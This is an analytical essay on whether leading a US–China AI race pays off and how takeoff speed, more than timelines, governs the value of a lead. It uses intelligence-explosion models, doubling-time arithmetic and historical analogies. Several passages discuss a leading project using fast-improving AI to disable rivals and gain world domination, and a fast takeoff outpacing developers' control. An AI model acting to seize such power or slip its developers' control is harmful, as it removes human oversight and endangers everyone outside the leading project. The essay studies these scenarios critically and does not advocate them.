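# Whether the payoff from leading an AI race depends on takeoff speed as well as timelines

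## What must be true for leading an AI race to pay off?

An AI race is a competition between countries, or between companies, to build the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. The competitor with the best AI at a given moment is the leader, and any rival behind it is a follower. Since about 2017, American officials and executives have described their country as being in such a race with China, and have used this to argue for more data centres, limits on the chips China may buy, and lighter regulation at home. Race policies are those justified by the need to reach advanced AI before a rival, and they depend on the premise that getting there first brings a lasting advantage. Whether the advantage lasts may depend on how fast AI improves after advanced AI arrives, which people often confuse with when it arrives.

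### Dates, speeds and leads

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. A forecast that AI will match human experts at most work by 2030 is a short timeline, and a forecast of 2070 is a long one. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. According to *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, a system in a fast takeoff might improve as much every day as language models did in the several years between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

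The date when AI matches human experts does not determine how quickly it moves far beyond them. AI could match them in 2028 and take until 2050 to move far beyond them, or match them in 2050 and do so by that summer. OpenAI distinguished timing from takeoff speed in a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI generally smarter than humans. In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, the company wrote that AGI could come soon or late and that takeoff could be slow or fast, which makes a "two-by-two matrix". Many at OpenAI thought early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of chips that better software could suddenly put to use. The date may therefore influence the speed. A single takeoff can also change pace. In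 *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's own copy of the statement, the company expects even a transition that starts slowly to go quickly in its final stages.

Continuous progress is improvement without sudden jumps. Computer processors improved this way, whereas the first nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power. Continuity is separate from speed. If AI's capability doubles in a year, then in a month, then in a week, it rises smoothly and very fast. "Gradual" usually means both continuous and slow. CeSIA notes that writers often treat "fast" and "discontinuous" as synonyms. Some of the disagreement about races comes from this habit.

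A lead can be measured in time or in capability. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and a lead in capability is how much better the leader's AI is at the same moment. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity for training and running AI. He equated that advantage to a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation, where a full generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

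The largest payoff that anyone attributes to a lead is a decisive strategic advantage, a term Nick Bostrom coined in *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A country that could destroy every rival's nuclear forces without serious losses would probably have one. Being much stronger than rivals is not enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was by all measures more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted.

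### The published case for racing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest humans. The essay reportedly influenced American policymakers. Aschenbrenner grants that the United States could fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and still keep the military balance, because strengths elsewhere would make up for it. He argues that superintelligence is different because it would speed up every other technology. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

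Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty to thirty years. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The comparison roughly fits if a century of progress takes ten years, because a lead of two or three years would then equal twenty or thirty at the old pace. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so he needs a separate argument that the advantage would hold against a country that has them.

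He also describes a faster case, an intelligence explosion in which AI improves AI research, which yields better AI, and so on. If that happens rapidly, he writes, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. So the lead he considers sufficient shrinks as takeoff speeds up. He also wants the lead for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the explosion to check its systems, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow.

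Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the idea into a proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, defined as AI that is at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies national priority. All twelve approved the report. Their stated reason is that a country ahead in the most important technologies, especially those where moving first pays, will gain power relative to its rival and profit economically for decades. They apply this reasoning to quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI, so it is a much weaker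 claim than Aschenbrenner's.

The White House published its own case for winning the AI race in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated excerpt from the Washington think tank CNAS, reprints the introduction. In it, the administration announces a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. The administration reasons that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It adds on the plan's official page that the United States should turn its current advantage into "an enduring global alliance" by exporting American AI systems, hardware and standards. This reasoning requires neither early AGI nor a fast takeoff, because the payoff it describes is closer to market share.

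Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the meaning of winning changed. Under President Biden, the ideas of short timelines, fast takeoffs and decisive strategic advantage became popular together in policy circles, and US policy settled on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. Several of President Trump's officials rejected the idea that AGI was near and came to see victory as the spread of American technology across the world.

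### Four assumptions and a finish line

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before they attack it. They find that it typically rests on four assumptions:

1. Building AGI, or some other very powerful AI, soon is technically feasible.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
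4. Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

Only the assumption about feasibility concerns timing. The size of the prize depends on the assumption that AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage. The argument is that AGI would automate most or all labour, large groups of AGI systems would then speed up economic and technological progress, and superiority in those fields would become military superiority. A government could believe that AGI is two years away and still decline to race if it thought one of those steps would fail.

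The assumption about rivals is also disputed. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who criticized the Commission for offering no evidence that the Chinese government intends to develop AGI for a decisive advantage. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across industries.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a goal state, a situation that settles who has won. Countries compete over economic output indefinitely, which is why "there is no GDP race". A decisive strategic advantage would be a goal state, and they are unsure what else could be. It would also explain the fear of losing, because without such an advantage the winner could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted jointly, and they might catch up in time. By this test, the Action Plan's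 contest over standards and exports is ordinary competition. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, make a similar objection to the space-race comparison. The space race had a goal state, reaching the Moon, but they argue that a military AI race could have a lasting winner only if the leader used its advantage to disable or permanently subordinate its rival.

Reaching AGI first might not bring a decisive advantage even if AI is powerful enough to provide one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI capability. Dominance may require a large gap, such as level 30 against a rival's level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine some level N that gives its owner dominance over everyone with weaker AI, including AI at level N − 1. If a fifteen-level gap is needed, the leader must be fifteen years ahead when each level takes a year, but only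 fifteen weeks ahead when each takes a week. The required lead depends on this speed of progress, not on the calendar year in which anyone reaches level 15.

### Alexander's argument from ordinary technologies

Alexander had made the same point with historical examples in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He first supposes that AI is a normal transformative technology, no more important than electricity, cars or computers, and asks who won those races. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world and America gained no special advantage. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as the companies they founded. The computer had many pioneers, and chip manufacturing ended up centred in Taiwan. Every developed country now has all three technologies. He concedes only one shift in power,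 a brief one when British code-breaking machines defeated the German Enigma cipher.

He then looks for technologies that did reward whoever came first, and finds them among weapons in wartime. Nuclear weapons are his main example, because they gave the United States a short monopoly and because they are "binary", meaning that a country either has them or does not. There is no slightly worse nuclear bomb that destroys half a city. By contrast, when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly worse and slightly less stealthy.

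To Alexander, AI seems like the bomber, because a country two years behind would still have a model, only a somewhat weaker one. The exception is a takeoff in which AI crosses a threshold and improves itself without limit. In that case, China could be six months ahead one night and have fusion power, nanotechnology and starships by the next morning. Alexander was sceptical of this in 2023 because compute was often the limiting resource. He concludes that anyone who insists that winning is crucial has assumed a fast takeoff, whether or not they realise it.

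A fast takeoff makes winning the race matter most, but it also gives developers the most reason to worry about losing control, because they have no chance to correct one version of an AI before a vastly stronger one replaces it. Alexander criticizes people who dismiss this worry on the grounds that AI is just another technology, but then refuse to slow down because China might win.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, came close to that position in August 2025. In a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he rejected the prediction of a rapid takeoff because the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid takeoff. He nevertheless welcomed this competition because it "helps America win the AI race". These statements are compatible because Sacks means something less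 than domination by winning. Transformer quotes him defining victory as a world that runs on American technology. Defining victory this way avoids Alexander's dilemma, but it also makes the lead less exceptional. Arbel and Tokson argue that such a lead is worth having, but that its costs and benefits should be weighed like those of a lead in any other industry.

Alexander's historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. It is close to true by definition that all developed countries have electricity, and this doesn't show what early adopters gained over countries that stayed poor. Alexander states that the balance of power did not change, but he does not measure it. Stealth is also an awkward example, because Arbel and Tokson, who share his conclusion, list stealth aircraft among the strongest counterexamples to the idea that knowledge leaks. They also list extreme ultraviolet lithography,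 the process for printing the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because they rest on industrial capacity, huge investment and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI advances spread through papers, software interfaces and the hiring of researchers.

### The claim to test

The claim is that if AI progress is gradual, a lead is worth little, whenever advanced AI arrives. Whether it arrives in 2028 or 2048, a follower some months behind would have AI almost as good as the leader's, and would soon have the same.

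Leading an AI race could pay off even if AI never makes a sudden jump. The leader's AI might help its researchers more than the follower's AI helps theirs, so that a small gap widens each year. Followers might also know how to build advanced AI but lack the industrial capacity to do it, as with lithography. Economic growth could widen the gap too. Aschenbrenner expects automated labour to raise growth to tens of percent a year, and the leader's output to far exceed everyone else's within a decade. Even a temporary lead might be enough for a country willing to use it in time, and Alexander himself accepts that AI could tip the balance in a badly timed war. Or the lead could be valuable mainly because it gives a careful developer time to make its systems safe.

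The date AGI arrives may matter because it affects who is ahead and by how much. Alexander expects China to overcome its chip shortage in the 2030s. If he is right, the United States would have a larger lead in compute if AGI arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2040, even at the same takeoff speed.

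## How could a fast takeoff turn a lead of months into a decisive one?

A lead of months could be decisive if the leader's AI goes from human level to far beyond it before the follower's AI reaches human level. Bostrom makes this argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, and Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" has the same structure.

### The lag between rivals and the length of the takeoff

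Bostrom compares the lag between the leading project and the next one with the length of the takeoff, which he measures from AI that matches a typical adult to AI vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. To estimate the lag, he looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
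| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The gap given for the fusion bomb fits 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one, but not the dates beside it.

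Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one lasting hours, days or weeks. That is shorter than any of these gaps, so the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before another began. A slow takeoff, in his terms, lasts many years or decades. Several projects would go through it together, and probably none would ever be far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, could produce either outcome.

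The six cases are a small sample, and all of them are machines that two superpowers built at great expense. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may resemble AI more closely, because they need no new factories. His example is public-key cryptography. British government cryptographers knew two of its most important ideas by the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. He finds it harder to give typical lags for large software projects, because they are released in instalments and competing products often do different things. But he doubts lags will shrink to nothing, because even a follower that watches the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach.

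Two projects can also go through a takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. Each project's AI takes nine months to get from human level to what he calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. It completes the takeoff three months later. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those three months to disable the other projects and make its control permanent.

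This result depends on progress speeding up towards the end. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first rider passes the top and accelerates downhill. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, argued in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate. If so, the leader can pull away only after the crossover.

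### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is on the same path as the leader, *L* months behind. The leader's AI is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's. With a six-month lead, that factor is about 1.4 if capability doubles once a year, 2 if it doubles every six months, and 64 if it doubles every month.

Whether a factor of 64 is enough depends on how large the leader was at the start. In the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. A six-month lead produces a factor of 10,000 only if capability doubles about every two weeks. A superpower needs a much smaller factor because it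 already has a large share of the world's economy and weapons. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

The gap also closes if progress levels off. Suppose each side's capability doubles every month for ten months and then stops at the same limit. A follower that starts six months late catches up six months after the leader stops.

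| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 times |
| 12 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 times |
| 14 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 times |
| 16 | 1,024 | 1,024 | none |

The advantage disappears as quickly as it appeared, within six months of the leader reaching the limit. Before then, the leader must either use it or stop the follower from reaching the limit too. The United States had such a temporary advantage with the fission bomb for 49 months, but did not gain control of the world.

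In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) adds that the follower only needs enough strength to resist the leader to survive, which usually takes less time to acquire than the strength to dominate. The leader may therefore lose its chance to dominate before the follower has fully caught up.

### How automated research could shorten the doubling time

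An intelligence explosion matters to a race because it would reduce *d*. Bostrom models an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of that effort itself, each improvement increases the effort available for the next.

In his illustrative model, capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable just under 18 months after the crossover. If two projects six months apart both follow this curve, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, the follower has improved less than fourfold since its own crossover, and the leader is about 260 times as capable. The lead is still six months, and neither project has made a sudden jump.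 But the model assumes that AI keeps getting easier to improve as it gets better, and that assumption is disputed.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate from data how strong this feedback is. They ask what would happen if AI took over every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Further progress would then have to come from software, which includes better training methods, data and ways of using a finished model.

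They estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, so the same result needs half the compute six months later. This is a compromise between two figures for language models. The research group Epoch estimated that training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. An informal analysis found that the amount of text a model could process per dollar had doubled every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Both figures predate the acceleration of 2026.

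Training an AI takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained an automated researcher could use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Eth and Davidson expect these copies to be equivalent to millions of top human researchers. Their rough guess is that this would cut the doubling time to a month or two. A six-month lead would then amount to a factor of 8 to 64, up from a factor of two.

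Progress might then keep accelerating or slow down again. Eth and Davidson explain the difference with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and each later doubling is slower still. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the research needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of AIs doing it.

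The number *r* is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates in what is called a software intelligence explosion, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

Suppose the leader fully automates its research six months before a follower, and its first doubling after that takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series takes less than three months. The leader would reach whatever physical limit ends the process about three months before the follower had automated its own research. If *r* is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The leader would be about 13 times ahead when the follower automated its research, but only about three times ahead six months after that. A fizzle therefore also gives the leader a temporary advantage, but it is smaller and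 starts to shrink without either side reaching a limit.

Epoch's central estimate of *r* for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed supply of chips. Either an explosion or a fizzle is possible within this range. They give a software intelligence explosion a probability of 30 to 60 percent if nobody adds chips and no social or political obstacle gets in the way.

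### Diminishing returns, scarce chips and training time

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that predictions of this kind rest on growth assumptions with too little support. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper, research productivity in chip-making has fallen eighteen-fold, so the industry needs about eighteen times as many researchers to improve chips at the same rate.

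The best circuits nevertheless went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, also by Harris. That is an increase of about 33 million times, or 25 doublings. The eighteenfold rise in researchers was just over four doublings, so each doubling of research effort went with about six doublings of transistors. This is close to Davidson's estimates of *r* for hardware, about 5 for AI chips and 7 over a longer period. Returns to chip research diminished strongly, but not enough to cause a fizzle.

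Thorstad's other point, that computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent, is harder to answer. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. According to another *Summary*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that if intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, AI has been getting harder to improve, and Bostrom has no basis for assuming in his illustrative model that it gets easier.

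How much a lead in capability matters depends on what "twice as capable" means. In chess, each fixed gain in Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning, so the same progress can look linear in points and exponential in odds. Eth and Davidson measure software by research output rather than test scores, so software has doubled if the same chips can do twice as much research. A 64-fold improvement is then as useful as having 64 times as many researchers of the same quality, which is different from having one mind 64 times as clever.

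It therefore matters whether copies of an AI are worth as much as additional researchers. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defends the singularity hypothesis against recent critics, and Kirk-Giannini debated the value of copies with readers online. He imagined copying a talented engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the first and can learn a new speciality. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree. Neither had data on large teams of identical AI researchers.

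Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one and much easier to defend. The weak version is less helpful in an argument about racing, because a short burst of progress can be dangerous without leaving one country permanently ahead. Their paper also isn't independent support for the estimates of *r*, since Davidson helped to write both.

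Compute could also hold progress back. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and they made their past discoveries while the supply of chips was growing quickly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models this with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *A*^*φ* *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is the amount of thinking done by humans or AIs (not the lead in time). The function *F* combines compute and thinking into one measure of research effort. The exponent *φ* describes whether further improvements get easier or harder to find, *λ* accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and *θ* sets the overall scale.

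Whether AI progress can keep accelerating depends mainly on how well thinking can replace compute, and *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* works out the conditions. If thinking is a poor replacement, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many automated researchers a company runs. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. If thinking is a good replacement, the chips no longer impose that cap, and the outcome depends on the returns to research, as in Eth and Davidson's model.

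Eth and Davidson expect research effort to substitute for some compute. More efficient software lets each experiment use less compute, and automated researchers could design experiments better and stop them sooner. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Still, Eth and Davidson regard the question as open, and this uncertainty is the main reason their estimate of *r* extends below 1.

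Training also takes time. If every new model needs two months of training, a six-month lead is worth three generations of models, no matter how many researchers are at work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the time for each trip around the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Eth and Davidson think companies could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the series could take up to twenty months. The second case is much less favourable to a leader six months ahead, because the follower would begin its own series long before the leader had finished. Forethought also describes faster-than-exponential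 growth that never heads to infinity in a finite time but could still produce a very large gap.

### Fast growth and sudden thresholds

None of these models contains a jump. Eth and Davidson say their analysis does not depend on one, because it assumes only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research.

A short lead could also be decisive if AI gained a critical capability at a sudden threshold. Suppose AI at one level could disable every rival's weapons, and AI slightly below that level could neither do this nor defend against it. A leader six months ahead would then have six months alone above the threshold, even if AI took twenty years to go from human level to far beyond it. The first nuclear weapons were close to this kind of threshold, and they didn't require science as a whole to speed up.

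If progress is smooth, the lead required depends on how quickly capability doubles, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example of numbered levels. A 64-fold advantage requires a six-year lead if capability doubles every year, but only a six-month lead if it doubles every month. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) reach a similar conclusion about companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argue that a discontinuity would strengthen the first-mover advantage, but that extremely rapid progress could also widen the gaps between companies until the leader could undermine the others. They say the idea that such a race has a definite endpoint is speculative.

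A sudden threshold and monthly doublings call for different evidence. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* separates the shape of progress before the takeoff from the speed of the takeoff, and suggests that some people who appear to disagree about one are really talking about the other. In its reconstruction of Christiano's case against a single winner, runners-up with almost equally capable AI could fight back until they caught up, which resembles Alexander's argument about stealth bombers. This is a good objection to a sudden threshold but a weaker one to monthly doublings, because an AI six months behind would no longer be almost as capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the page also quotes, likewise expects an intelligence explosion to widen the gap in his own model of competing projects.

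The researcher Eric Drexler, quoted on the same page, doubts that a fast takeoff would begin in a world like the present one. He expects people to have AI powerful enough to decide conflicts before then. The follower would therefore enter the takeoff with advanced AI of its own, and perhaps with defences it had built with AI. This would raise the factor the leader needs, so the leader would also need a longer lead in time.

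The speed of a takeoff is separate from the shape of progress before it, which also weakens David Sacks's argument that similar scores among the leading models rule out a rapid takeoff. When capability doubles every six months, two companies six months apart differ by a factor of two, which can easily look like a tie. If the doubling time later fell to a month, the same six-month gap would be a factor of 64. Similar scores are evidence that no company has pulled away yet, but they are weak evidence about what would happen once AI took over the research.

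## Can a leader pull away when progress is gradual?

The best-known argument that a leader can't pull away when progress is gradual comes from Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano predicts that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

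### Why Christiano expects close rivals

In the online debate Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks the essay and Christiano defends it. Christiano's case against a decisive strategic advantage is mainly about investment. He argues that if an AI could give its owner such an advantage, rivals could have spent less money a little earlier to gain a large military advantage, and used it to seize the project. Similarly, if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone would have had good reason to raise half as much six months earlier for an AI that merely transformed it.

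Christiano expects companies to be investing hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars by then, which makes it "hard to pull ahead", though still possible. He thinks leaps like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, occur when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led. He says his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

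Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia, already the leading maker of AI chips, could keep its lead while charging, by Christiano's estimate, ten times the cost. Christiano guessed that the lead would not last, because Google had caught up quickly with its own chips, and predicted that Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the world's most valuable company in 2024, even though chips improved gradually throughout and its rivals had strong reasons to catch up. This is only one case, and a lead in chips differs from a lead in AI.

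Yudkowsky mainly objects to the idea that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect. He points out that a nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more neutrons on average, but grows exponentially if each produces 1.001. He also knows of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. Both are arguments for sudden thresholds, so if he is right, progress won't be gradual in its effects. Even if he is wrong, a leader might still be able to pull away.

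### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Others built on Christiano's work to argue more broadly that no single project would dominate. They expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many projects that trade with and steal from one another. Even if one project got ahead, others would be only slightly weaker and could form a coalition against it. Christiano described the future as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

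Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that description and argued that a single project might dominate anyway. His argument has four premises:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and an AI project could plausibly have one.
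4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that the takeoff lasts.

He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project or one AI would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

Kokotajlo supports the first premise with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910.

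For the fourth premise, Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with technology, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. He also doesn't expect investors to become 10 to 100 times less patient, and points to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he said was losing around a billion dollars a year at the time. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thinks secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from one company, and Britain would have had to keep its secrets for decades.

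In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months midway through the takeoff. He compares those six months to 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but six months at 10 to 100 times the speed is only 5 to 50 years. At the lower end, the leader would fall well short of the 30 years it needs.

Readers questioned the historical comparison. One commenter argued that the Germany of 1939 depended on trade and industry that did not exist in 1910, and that its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe and used its factories, then conceded that the commenter might be right. A country far ahead in AI could have a similar weakness if it relied on foreign chip factories.

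Another commenter recalled that new battleship designs gave little lasting advantage, because every country with the necessary shipyards adopted them and the arms race started again. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany launched its first comparable ship two years later. The new design also made Britain's older battleships obsolete. A 30-year lead would plausibly have been overwhelming, but Kokotajlo's examples give little evidence of how a country could get one.

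One commenter objected that the 30-year figure comes from large countries and does not apply to a billion-dollar AI project, which is only about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with an even smaller fraction of the region's wealth and ruled the region three years later, and that Francisco Pizarro did much the same in Peru. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic weakened his enemies.

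### Leads in time and leads in ideas

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He now thought his main mistake was confusing a lead in time with a lead in ideas, meaning the number of discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. No commenter had noticed this, though they had often attacked his fourth premise, that the leader could keep its lead.

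He explains the difference with a simple model. Several projects discover ideas, and each can either share an idea with everyone or hoard it. Other projects can use a hoarded idea only if they discover it independently. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones.

Suppose each project gains 10 ideas a year, and the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks. The leader is then three years ahead, because the follower needs that long to gain 30 ideas. Under Kokotajlo's first premise, dominance requires a 30-year lead, which is 300 ideas at this rate. Progress then becomes ten times faster, so each project gains 100 ideas a year.

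| | Before the speed-up | After, if projects hoard every idea | After, if nearly every idea is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas gained per year | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Leader's lead in time | 3 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Lead in time needed for dominance | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |

If projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, the leader speeds up first, and the follower speeds up three years later, when it has made the same discoveries. By then the leader is 300 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. The leader's lead is now just long enough for dominance, because it is still three years while the lead required has fallen.

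If nearly every idea is public, both projects speed up together, because the discoveries that make research faster reach both at once. The leader still has its 30 private ideas, but the follower can now gain 30 ideas in about four months. The lead needed for dominance has fallen from 30 years to 3, and the actual lead from 3 years to 0.3, so the leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars pushed by a strong wind that provides most of their acceleration.

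Kokotajlo therefore concluded that leads in time shrink automatically as general progress speeds up. For a project that produces only a small part of that progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

A commenter asked whether dominance would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and admitted his model was "a bit janky". Counting ideas can also exaggerate the leader's advantage. If the leader goes from 200 ideas to 2,000 while the follower goes from 100 to 1,000, the gap grows tenfold, but the leader still has twice as many ideas. The ratio grows only if ideas start doubling faster and the leader keeps enough of its lead in time.

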